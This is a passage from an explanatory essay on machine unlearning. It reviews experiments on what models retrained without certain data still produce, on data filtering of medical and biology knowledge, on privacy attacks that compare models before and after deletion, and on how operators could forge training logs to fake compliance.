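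The examples in S also don't determine how much the model should forget. A forget set of travel essays about Paris could represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France, everything about Paris, or travel writing in general. Each choice gives a different S_full, and so a different retrained model for the unlearned model to match.

For some skills, there is no sensible choice of S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, the ability to find the boundaries of objects in an image, and exclude such general capabilities from their definition. Almost any photograph can help a network learn it. If S_full contained all of them, hardly anything would be left to train on, and the reference network would have learned almost nothing. Deleting a random half of the photographs would not help, because the network would learn to find edges nearly as well from the other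 half.

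## What do models actually retrained without the data still produce?

Several research groups have trained models from scratch without particular data and tested what the models could still do, with widely varying results. Language models recited about 40% of the passages removed from their training data, but only about 1% when researchers also removed text that partly overlapped with those passages. Models trained without medical text did no better than guessing on medical exams.

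### Passages that a model could recite

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* contains the most direct test. Researchers from Google and Stanford trained four language models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The models had between about 0.3 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and all four trained on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, the researchers then took three steps:

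1. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue with whichever token it rated most likely. If the next 25 tokens matched the document exactly, they put the 50-token passage on a list.
2. They removed the listed passages from the training data.
3. They trained a new model of the same size from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same 25-token openings.

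The list contained 76,648 passages for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest.

The researchers tried four versions of the second step. The mildest removed only exact copies of listed passages. The other three moved a 50-token window across the whole dataset and deleted the window's text wherever that text shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any listed passage. The table shows the percentage of listed passages that the retrained models still completed word for word.

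| Model size (parameters) | Exact copies removed | 20-token overlaps removed | 10-token overlaps removed | 5-token overlaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 billion | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| *Share of all training data removed* | *0.05%* | *0.6%* | *1.6%* | *31%* |

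Certified unlearning uses these retrained models as its reference, with the deleted text as the forget set. The 1.6-billion-parameter model retrained without exact copies of the 151,598 listed passages still recited about 60,700 of them. An exact unlearning method given the same forget set should produce a model that recites about as many.

The 40% could be misleading in either direction. A single different token counts as a failure, so a retrained model may have kept the content of many passages that it no longer reproduced exactly. But the researchers had chosen the passages because the original model completed them. Training is random, and a second model trained on the *unchanged* data would probably have failed to complete some of them too, so the deletion may account for somewhat less than the whole drop from 100% to 40%.

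### Why the passages survived

The researchers picked six surviving passages at random, two from each of the three milder versions of the filter, and searched the original training data for text that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens. They checked only six because the search took so much computation, and they found near-duplicates for all six.

One deleted passage that a retrained model still produced was a sentence quoting the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other pages quoted the same amendment with a different introduction or with a few words left out, so they did not match the deleted passage exactly. Another deleted passage came from a website that sells essays and used the same paragraph on many pages, changing only the title of the essay.

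With stricter filters, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns. After the removal of all 5-token overlaps, they included the ten times table, an alphabetical list of abbreviations for US states, and a heading repeated over and over. The researchers tested whether the surviving passages could be completed by the original GPT-2, which had trained on other data, and by a model trained on a separate part of the web collection. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to judge whether each passage merely continued a pattern. On all three measures, stricter filters left a larger share of predictable passages.

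The researchers found no creative generalization, meaning completions that go beyond reconstructing similar text or continuing a recognizable pattern. This finding matters as much as the 40%. The experiment provides no evidence that a model can compose somebody's deleted paragraph from general knowledge.

Six traced passages are a small sample, but the table supports the same explanation. Removing 20-token overlaps instead of only exact copies took out about another 0.5% of the data, and the share of passages that survived fell from about 40% to 8%. Most of the passages that survived exact-copy removal must have depended on that small amount of closely matching text. The last column is harder to interpret because the 5-token filter deleted nearly a third of the dataset, including much text that had little to do with the listed passages.

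One text that passed that filter was a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. The opening gave Washington's dates and the beginning of Adams's, and the retrained model supplied the rest of Adams's dates, then Jefferson and Madison with theirs. A model can continue a times table by rule, but it has to learn these names and dates, probably from other documents that gave them in different wording, such as "Adams served from 1797 to 1801".

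### Reconstructing a text from damaged copies

The same researchers then tried to make a model recite a text without training it on an intact copy. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. For each text, they made up to 2,000 damaged copies and used them to fine-tune existing models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters.

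Some kinds of damage to the copies did little to prevent recitation. In one test, the researchers replaced about half of the tokens in every copy with random ones, choosing different positions each time, and even the smallest model learned to recite the original. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case changes nearly all the tokens, because a language model splits "string" and "stRing" into different pieces, but this usually failed to prevent recitation too. Cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens worked much better, and most models failed to put it back together.

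The ordinary web is unlikely to contain 2,000 damaged copies of one paragraph, so this tests what is possible rather than what usually happens. It shows that an operator can search for shared runs of tokens and find nothing to delete, even though the data still contain the whole text. Larger models were generally better at reconstructing the text.

### Cartoon characters from licensed photographs

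The evidence from image models is less controlled, because nobody trained the same model with and without the disputed pictures. CommonCanvas, the image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse, was trained only on openly licensed images. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that there were roughly 70 million of them, less than 3% of the size of LAION, a standard collection of web images. People still rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, a well-known image generator.

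In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a model retrained without Disney's own drawings. It can still generate pictures of Mickey Mouse, although its only training images of him were personal photographs. The paper shows one of the generated pictures next to one of those photographs.

Alkhatib and colleagues used CommonCanvas to produce recognizable pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. SpongeBob appeared with his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. Next to each character's generated pictures, they print a training photograph of that character, and they concede in an appendix that some of the licensed images contained the characters' features. So although they describe SpongeBob's image as absent from the training data, the pictures don't show that a model can produce a character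 it never saw.

The model had therefore been trained on images of SpongeBob, who appeared in some of the licensed photographs. As with the Sixth Amendment, the content reached the model in a form that the selection rule was not designed to catch.

The characters' names may have come from outside the licensed collection. The photographs lacked suitable captions, so CommonCanvas's developers used a captioning model to generate them. If that model had already learned to recognize Mickey Mouse from other data, it could have put his name in the caption of a photograph that showed him, and CommonCanvas would have learned to connect his name with his appearance.

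Alkhatib and colleagues show a few examples of such pictures from CommonCanvas, made with different random seeds and different settings for how closely the model follows the prompt. The examples prove that the model can draw these characters, but they don't establish how often it does.

Even a filter designed to remove a whole kind of content can leave some behind. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train an image generator only on photographs, without any art. Photographs often show art by accident, such as tapestries, logos or sculptures, so the researchers removed images whose captions contained certain keywords, then images that a separate model rated as similar to art-related terms. They checked samples of 10,000 images by hand and found artwork in 315 before filtering and 72 after. At that rate, a million filtered photographs would still include about 7,200 with artwork. Knowledge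 of art could also enter through the component that reads the prompts, so the researchers used one that might know about art from text but had no visual knowledge of it.

### A classifier that lost accuracy but kept its coverage

Alkhatib and colleagues also compared an ImageNet classifier with versions retrained without a forget set of photographs. The original labelled 84% of those photographs correctly. The retrained versions averaged 33%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

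They put more weight on a second measurement, which hardly changed. It comes from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. An analyst runs the model on separate calibration photographs and chooses a probability cutoff low enough that the correct label is above it for 95% of them. For a new photograph, the set contains every label above the cutoff. The set *covers* the photograph if it includes the correct label.

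Alkhatib and colleagues report that the sets missed the correct label at a rate of 0.06 before retraining and 0.08 afterwards. Their table marks these numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions, because a miss rate of 0.06% would be about 80 times lower than the 5% the method aimed for. If so, coverage fell from about 94% to about 92%. Alkhatib and colleagues take this as a sign that even a retrained model can fail to forget.

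Coverage alone can't show that, because a set can cover the right label just by being large. A set of all 1,000 labels always covers it, and a set of 950 labels drawn at random covers it 95% of the time. Suppose that for a photograph of a tabby cat, the original model's set contains only "tabby cat", while the retrained model's set contains 60 labels, including "tabby cat" and "doormat". Both count as covered, but the second set gives very little information about what is in the picture.

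The calibration step makes this outcome likely. When a model gives correct labels lower probabilities, calibration lowers the cutoff, and the sets grow until they cover about 95% of the calibration photographs again. If the forget set comes from the same distribution as those photographs, the method guarantees at least 95% coverage on average for any model, even one with random weights.

Alkhatib and colleagues don't report the average size of the sets, which would settle the matter. They also don't describe how they chose the forget set, and 33% accuracy is strange for either of the usual choices. Retrained models should be about as accurate on randomly chosen forget photographs as on any new ones, and they should get almost none right if the researchers deleted entire classes, since the models would never have trained on those labels. Much shorter retraining could also explain the low accuracy.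 The 33% is better evidence of surviving knowledge than the coverage is, but it is hard to generalize from without knowing what the researchers deleted.

Alkhatib and colleagues give another example, a language model that still used terms from the Harry Potter novels after its developers had tried to make it unlearn the books. The developers had modified an existing model without retraining it from scratch, so the example shows incomplete removal and isn't evidence about retrained models.

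### Leaving out a whole subject

Developers who want a model to lack some dangerous knowledge can filter the subject out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* tests this approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtering targeted virology, genetic engineering and other biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to test in public.

A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers. The strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage, which used more specialized material.

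The researchers tested the target knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. In one version, the model saw all four options. In the other, it never saw the options together, and the researchers checked which one it rated the most probable continuation of the question.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Target biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
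| Target biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filtered model did no better than guessing without the answer options, but with them it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The researchers suspect, with good reason, that models pick up tricks for multiple-choice questions. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, better than either model's score in the table. They had therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

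A failed experiment also suggests that the model uses test-taking tricks. The researchers added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping to confuse the model further, but this often raised its scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

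The filtering did little visible harm to the model's other abilities. The strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the general average by half a point. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored many. That model averaged 57.9% on the general tests, slightly above the unfiltered one, and scored 34.0% and 26.8% on the target biology. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%. The researchers warn that removing so many documents could have effects that standard tests miss.

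They also compared filtering with a form of suppression called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of the unwanted material. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models' scores on the target biology did not change. The filtered models were also much more resistant to fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the target biology itself. Fine-tuning can easily undo suppression because the knowledge is still in the weights, whereas a model that never learned the material has to learn it from the new data.

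### Filtering words instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested more selective filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained one set of models without medical documents. For another, they used a classifier to identify medical tokens and replaced only those tokens with a placeholder.

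The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores in biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. The models with token filtering answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model when writing answers in their own words.

Rathi and Radford measure the loss by how little computation it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one does. For the largest model, this was about a 7,000th of the computation with token filtering and about a 30th with document filtering. Both gaps grew as the models got larger.

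The difference between 7,000 and 30 shows how much a model can learn from fragments. A filter that judges whole documents will usually keep a recipe blog that contains two sentences about diabetes. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, which picked up basic French from the few French quotations in its English training documents. A stricter document filter would catch more of these fragments but also remove more of the harmless text around them. In tests with a medium-sized model, token filtering always damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

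Rathi and Radford also cite a 2025 Anthropic project by Chen and colleagues as evidence that document filtering works against knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as producing insults, than on scientific facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still elicit it. The paper suggests that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude without any precise knowledge. It did not test this hypothesis by filtering both kinds of content in the same way.

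### Putting the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by having a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers on the target subject. It then posed each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

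This is experimental support for the argument about "ununlearning." Circuit breaking did impair the models' ability to use an abstract on the target subject, so a model with both treatments resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. But none of the models resisted an attack in which the researchers first fine-tuned them on the target biology and then supplied the abstract.

A search tool has the same effect as a user who supplies the information, because it puts retrieved text into the model's prompt. The researchers point out that a person with access to the search tool could also look up the information without the model. The filtered model might still help that person understand what they found.

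### What decides whether deleted content survives

In the retraining experiment with GPT-2-style models, about 60% of the passages that the 1.6-billion-parameter model could recite disappeared once the exact copies were removed. Another 39% or so disappeared when the researchers also removed everything with a 5-token overlap, and about 1% remained. These shares describe memorized openings of web pages, which often consist of standard wording, so they would be different for private letters or medical records.

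What a retrained model still produces depends partly on how unique the deleted content is. If a passage exists in one place and nothing else resembles it, deleting that one copy should be enough. The document with the random 12-digit code is the clearest case. A person who wants a private letter deleted has a much better chance of success than a studio that wants to remove a famous character, because strangers have photographed the character at theme parks and in costume.

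What a retrained model still produces depends partly on how completely the operator removes the copies. The studio's drawings, the fans' photographs and the captions all carry the same content, but a rule based on licences treats them differently. Text has the same problem on a smaller scale, since changing one word prevents an exact match. Broader rules find more copies but also delete more unrelated data. In the GPT-2-style experiment, going from 10-token to 5-token overlaps reduced the survivors from 2.6% to 1.1% of the list, while the share of data deleted rose from 1.6% to 31%. Labelling by meaning, as the medical classifier did, avoids deleting some of the unrelated data, but only if the classifier can recognize the subject.

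What a retrained model still produces depends partly on how much of the deleted material can be inferred from the remaining data. Filtering the training data will not stop a model from continuing the alphabet or the ten times table. Removing a specialized subject can work well, because the details of virology cannot be inferred from unrelated text such as recipes and football reports. The result is less certain when the deleted material is easy to infer from what remains.

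That last factor also depends on the model, and the experiments give mixed results on model size. Filtering out medical content became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but larger models were better at recovering a text from damaged copies. The share of surviving passages barely changed between 0.8 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained from scratch in these text experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was weak even for its size. Current leading models are far better at reasoning, so we can't infer from these results how much such a model would work out from the remaining data.

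## Does matching a retrained model keep the deleted records private?

A certificate protects a deleted record from someone who sees only one model, released after the deletion, as long as the choice of what to delete did not depend on earlier models. That person learns hardly more about the record than they would from a model retrained without it. Even if every published model satisfies its certificate, this protection can fail when people choose their deletions in response to a published model, when the operator's software keeps information between deletions, or when someone has saved a copy of the old model.

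### When requests respond to a published model

An adaptive deletion request depends on what earlier published models revealed. Chourasia and Shah illustrate this with a "model" that is just the sum of its training data. Suppose an observer wants to know whether the original data were {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. The operator publishes the sum. If it is negative, everyone with a negative record requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a non-negative record does.

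| Original data | First sum | Deleted records | Remaining data | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react can infer a past record from the new sum alone. A sum of 2 means the data once included −1, and a sum of −2 means they once included 1. Yet both deletions are exact, because each new sum is what retraining on the remaining data would give.

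Retraining without a record removes its direct effect on the model, but not any effect it had on which other records remain in the dataset. The certificate guarantees only that the unlearned and retrained models are indistinguishable for each fixed forget set, so the choice of forget set can reveal something about the deleted records without violating the guarantee.

Chourasia and Shah describe a more realistic case. A published model lets someone identify a person in the training data, and many members of that person's group then request deletion. The next model has learned much less about the group, so an observer could infer which group the person belonged to.

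They also show that a deleted value can stay visible. Suppose an operator publishes the median of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which is 30. Two people then replace their records, 10 and 50, with the published value. If the owner of the original 30 now replaces it with 5, the median of the new data (5, 20, 30, 30 and 40) is still 30. In the general version, an observer who sees only the release after the tenth such edit can identify the deleted value with at least 99.2% probability.

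### When sharded retraining stops matching retraining

Adaptive requests can also make a deletion inexact. Sharded retraining assigns records to shards at random, and the remaining records stay in their shards after a deletion. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset with two copies of every record, split at random into three shards. Each shard's model returns the correct label for its own records and "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the records.

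Suppose people delete exactly the records the system gets right. Both copies of every remaining record are in the same shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the records again, and the retrained system would get about two-thirds of them right.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the idea on SISA with three sets of small images, making each shard's model public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about records they trained on, so the researchers guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of the right label. They deleted the records they guessed were in the first half of the shards, then checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. After full retraining, the first half would be less accurate half the time. The measured rate differed enough from that to show that the deletions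 no longer matched retraining.

Methods that use no randomness, or draw it only after a request arrives, do not have this problem. The sum uses no randomness, so it matches retraining no matter how people choose their requests, but it still revealed the deleted record.

### What stored computations can leak

Many methods save partial results so that later deletions take less work. These results can carry information about a deleted record into later models.

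Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a certain diagnosis after every deletion, adding fresh random noise each time. Its software stores whether the first patient to request deletion had the diagnosis and, if so, adds 1 to every later count. With Laplace noise of scale 2, each count satisfies a certificate with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.

If the deleted patient was equally likely to have the diagnosis or not, an observer who knows the remaining patients can guess correctly from one count 61% of the time. Averaging many counts reduces the noise but preserves the 1 that a diagnosis would add, so after a hundred releases the observer can be right about 96% of the time.

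In Chourasia and Shah's example, the leak shrinks over time, with release j leaking at most ε/j about the deleted record. Because these amounts add up to an unlimited total, the paper concludes that an observer will eventually identify the record. This doesn't follow, because the total describes the most revealing possible outcomes, which are very unlikely. At ε = 0.5, even someone who saw infinitely many releases would guess correctly less than two-thirds of the time. The conclusion does hold for procedures like the hospital's, where the leak stays the same size.

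Saved results are harmless if the deleted record never influenced them, so SISA discards the checkpoints that the record affected. This is harder to be sure of when a method keeps a private model between approximate deletions, because errors from earlier deletions can carry over.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

In the earlier example, the published mean of five values was 40, and an observer needed to know the other four to work out the fifth. If the analyst properly deletes the fifth value and publishes the new mean, 25, the observer can work it out from the two means alone. The five values total 200 and the remaining four total 100, so the deleted value was 100.

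*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of attack that use both the model before deletion and the model after it. Deletion inference identifies the deleted record, and deletion reconstruction recovers some or all of its content.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested deletion inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record has been deleted. They trained a model, deleted one record from the training data and retrained from scratch. The attacker used a classifier trained on imitation models to compare the confidence scores that the two models gave a record. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

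| Data and type of model | Attack using the old model only | Attack using both models |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY (169 features, 9 classes), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult (incomes), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), large neural network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The first two models revealed almost nothing on their own, because their outputs for training records were much like their outputs for new ones. Comparing the old and new models isolated the small change that one record had caused. The attack hardly worked on the digit classifier, so the danger depends on the model and the data. The attack was also weaker against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging several models dilutes the effect of each record.

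### Recovering the whole record

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered deleted records from linear regression models, again after full retraining. Their attack relies on this equation:

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights before and after the deletion, x is the deleted record's input, and α is a single number. C is a matrix built from the inputs of all the records in the original training data. Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives a multiple of the deleted input.

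Suppose four people have the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the target values 2, 4, 6 and 18. The best-fitting line is 7.5 + 2.5x. Without the fourth person's record, it is 5 + x, so the deletion changes the two weights by 2.5 and 1.5. In this dataset, C multiplies the first change by 4 (the number of people) and the second by 20 (the sum of the squared inputs), which gives 10 and 30. Each result is the gap between the deleted target and the new model's prediction, multiplied by the deleted record's input for that weight. The first weight's input is always 1, so the gap is 10 and the deleted input is 30/10 = 3. The new model predicts 5 + 3 = 8 for that input, so the deleted target was 8 + 10 = 18.

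The attacker can estimate C using public data from the same population instead of the training data. On income data from three US states, Bertran and colleagues recovered deleted records almost perfectly. Attacks on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing whether a record was in the training data.

The noise in a certified method may not prevent this attack. In the Newton-step method of Guo and colleagues, the operator draws the secret random numbers b once, before the original training, and deletion doesn't change them. The change in the weights is therefore H⁻¹Δ, with no added noise. An attacker who can estimate H can calculate Δ, which depends directly on the deleted record.

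### Extracting deleted text from language models

A similar comparison works on language models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on several datasets, then deleted 10% of the data and repeated the fine-tuning without it. The attacker had both versions of each model and the first half of each deleted text, and tried to recover the second half word for word.

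The attack favours words that were much more likely under the old model than under the new one. Suppose the old model gives "influenza" a probability of 0.20 and "asthma" 0.15 as the next word in a patient's record, while the new model gives them 0.20 and 0.02. "Influenza" is the more likely word under the old model alone. At the setting used for Phi-1.5, the attack squares the old probability and divides by the new one. "Influenza" scores 0.2 and "asthma" scores 1.125, so the attack selects "asthma". It also excludes words that were extremely unlikely under the old model.

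The table shows the percentage of deleted texts that the attacker recovered exactly.

| Dataset and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

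The deletion worked very well against people who never had the old model, but it made more of the deleted text recoverable for those who had kept a copy. Comparing the old and new models helped less as the old model memorized more, because more of the text could already be recovered from the old model alone. The models were small and older, and had just trained on the deleted text, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an attacker could extract from a large model's pretraining data.

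### Exposing people who never asked for deletion

A deletion can also reveal other people's records. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median again. If the values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the published median is 30. Alice then has her value, 50, deleted. With four values left, the operator publishes the lower of the middle two as the median. That is 20, the value of someone who didn't request a deletion.

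The median reveals somebody's exact value even without deletions, so the privacy loss could come from the median itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that an operator can perform once with differential privacy but that becomes unsafe when people can delete records.

In a simplified version, the operator reports approximately how many values have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed many copies of every possible value, with the number of copies of each a multiple of three. To ask about a group of values, the attacker deletes two copies of each value in it. The attacker's remaining copies of each now leave a remainder of 1, so the total leaves a remainder of 2 only if somebody else's record contains that value. The reported number is therefore approximately the number of other people's records in the group. Deleting a third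 copy of each value makes the attacker's counts multiples of three again, and the attacker can ask about another group.

With enough such questions, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the other records, unless the answers contain a lot of noise. A stronger version of the attack works even if the number of records the attacker controls grows arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The task is artificial, but it shows that perfect retraining does not by itself protect the people whose records remain.

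The effect in ordinary models seems smaller. Chen and colleagues' attacks on records that stayed in the training data scored below 0.6. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods on six datasets and found that unlearning also made retained records easier to identify. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that comparing the two models exposed retained records more than either model did alone.

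### What the remedies cost

Chourasia and Shah want deletion to be *stateless*, meaning that it cannot use hidden results that deleted records may have influenced. This would rule out the hospital's software, but it can require more computation. They compare two versions of one gradient-based method. The version without hidden state saves less computation, and the gap grows slowly as deletions accumulate.

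For adaptive requests, Chourasia and Shah add differential privacy for the records that remain. If a published model reveals little about any one record, people's reactions to the model can't depend much on that record. Suppose the guarantee for requests chosen in advance has a limit of 0.1, and each model's privacy limit is also 0.1. If the requests respond to ten earlier models, the limit becomes 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1. They also prove that deleted records can stay private under adaptive requests only if the remaining records have some privacy too.

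This privacy reduces accuracy. For their own method with a convex loss, halving the privacy limit doubles the bound on the extra error. Cohen and colleagues object that the definition also forbids useful things, such as publishing an exact sum or running a public bulletin board that lets people remove their posts.

Differential privacy also makes the old and new models harder to compare. On Insta-NY, training both models with an epsilon of 4.64 reduced the success of one of Chen and colleagues' attacks from 0.976 to 0.519. Publishing only the predicted label reduced it to 0.546 without changing the training, but other researchers have shown that attackers can largely recover the confidence scores from labels.

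Gupta and colleagues use differential privacy to hide the random assignment of records to shards, rather than the records themselves. The system adds noise to the shards' votes, and each prediction uses up part of a privacy budget. If the budget is 0.5 with a delta of 0.00001, and each prediction uses 0.001, the operator must retrain everything after about 2,700 predictions.

Even then, the proven guarantee is weak. Let x be the number of shards times the square of the total privacy limit. Ignoring constant factors, the certificate's epsilon is at least x and its delta is at least e^(−x/2). Lowering delta to 0.00001 requires an x of about 23, so epsilon is also at least about 23, which guarantees practically nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems rarely give useful numbers in practice, although modest noise was enough to defeat their attack on SISA.

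### Guarantees for a whole series of models

Kuang and Xia certify the whole series of published models, even when deletion requests depend on earlier models. If they added independent noise to each release, the amount would have to grow with the number of deletions allowed. They avoid most of this increase by keeping the noise from the previous release and adding a little more each time. But they compare the series with a series of retrained models, and an observer can also learn about deleted records by comparing retrained models with one another.

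Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, therefore require later answers to depend only on the remaining data, as with retraining, and the whole series of answers to be differentially private. Adding or removing a single update, such as one deletion request, can then have little effect on what an observer sees across the whole series.

For sums, histograms and some kinds of clustering, meeting both requirements reduces accuracy about as much as meeting the privacy requirement alone. One method reuses noise across releases. With 1,024 releases, each answer contains up to 11 separate pieces of noise, and the epsilon for the whole series is 22 times that of a single noisy answer. A person who joins and later leaves makes two updates, which weakens the protection further.

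Meeting both the privacy and unlearning requirements reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. For example, when counting the distinct values in a dataset, a method that only has to be private can be very accurate on easy data, but Kaplan and colleagues prove that a method meeting both requirements must have a large error even if nobody ever deletes anything.

Cohen and colleagues propose a less demanding rule: an observer must not learn more about the remaining records than the first model and the deleted values already reveal. This rule permits exact sums and bulletin boards, but it protects only people whose records remain. Someone who compares the sums before and after a deletion may still learn the deleted value.

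### Does a right to erasure cover the old model?

Chourasia and Shah exclude before-and-after attacks from their definition. They argue that the right to be forgotten does not cover these attacks, because the attacks rely on information the operator published before the request. Cohen and colleagues mention a related argument, that Alice may accept the risk if she understands it and still wants her data deleted.

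These arguments are most convincing when the old model already revealed the record, since the operator cannot take back copies that other people have saved. They are less convincing for the linear regressions, where the old model revealed very little and publishing the new one made the record recoverable. Alice also cannot accept the risk on behalf of the people whose records remain.

An operator can reduce the exposure by handling several deletion requests together. Chourasia and Shah note that the law typically allows about a month to comply. On Insta-NY, deleting ten of 5,000 records at once instead of one lowered Chen and colleagues' attack score from 0.972 to 0.842, still far better than guessing.

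## Can an outsider check that a certificate is true?

An outsider can't confirm a certificate by examining the released model. The certificate is about how often a procedure produces each kind of model, and the released model is a single result of that procedure. Suppose an analyst publishes the mean of 20, 40 and 60, which is 40, and the person who reported 40 asks for it to be deleted. The mean of the other two values is also 40, so the analyst would publish the same number whether they recalculated the mean or ignored the request.

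Training a neural network with and without a particular record rarely produces the same weights, but many certified methods add Gaussian noise to every weight. Any set of weights could then have come from training with the record or without it, though with different probabilities.

People who contribute photographs can test for deletion by adding a small symbol to each one and giving it a wrong label before handing it over. A model trained on the photographs learns to connect the symbol with that label. If the symbol still triggers the label after deletion, the operator probably hasn't removed the photographs. If it no longer does, the operator may have removed them or may only have trained the model to ignore the symbol. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites research showing that a dishonest operator can game such tests.

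### How an operator can forge a training log

The operator could instead hand over a log of the retraining, with the saved checkpoints, the batch of records used at each step and the training settings. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step with the listed batch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Computers can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding slightly, so the verifier accepts any difference below some threshold.

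*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how an operator could pass this check without retraining, by a method it calls forging. The operator keeps every checkpoint from the original run and changes only the batches in the log. For each batch that contains the deleted record, the operator looks for a replacement without it that would have moved the weights by nearly the same amount.

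Suppose a model has a single weight that estimates an average, and each training step moves the weight part of the way towards the average of the batch. A batch of 10 and 50 moves it towards 30, and so does a batch of 20 and 40. If the person who reported 50 requests deletion, the operator can log the batch as 20 and 40, and the verifier will still reproduce the next checkpoint exactly.

Researchers originally designed these logs to prove who had trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a whole training run, but an operator faking a deletion already has a genuine log and only needs to alter the steps that used the record.

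In a real network, a forged batch has to match the changes in thousands of weights at once. Thudi and colleagues prove that this becomes easier with larger batches, because an average over many records varies less. If the update from one record has a total variance of σ², the update from a batch of b records is more than t away from the mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). Two large batches from the same population therefore tend to produce similar updates. Their strongest theorem assumes that the operator can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data, and that the verifier tolerates some error.

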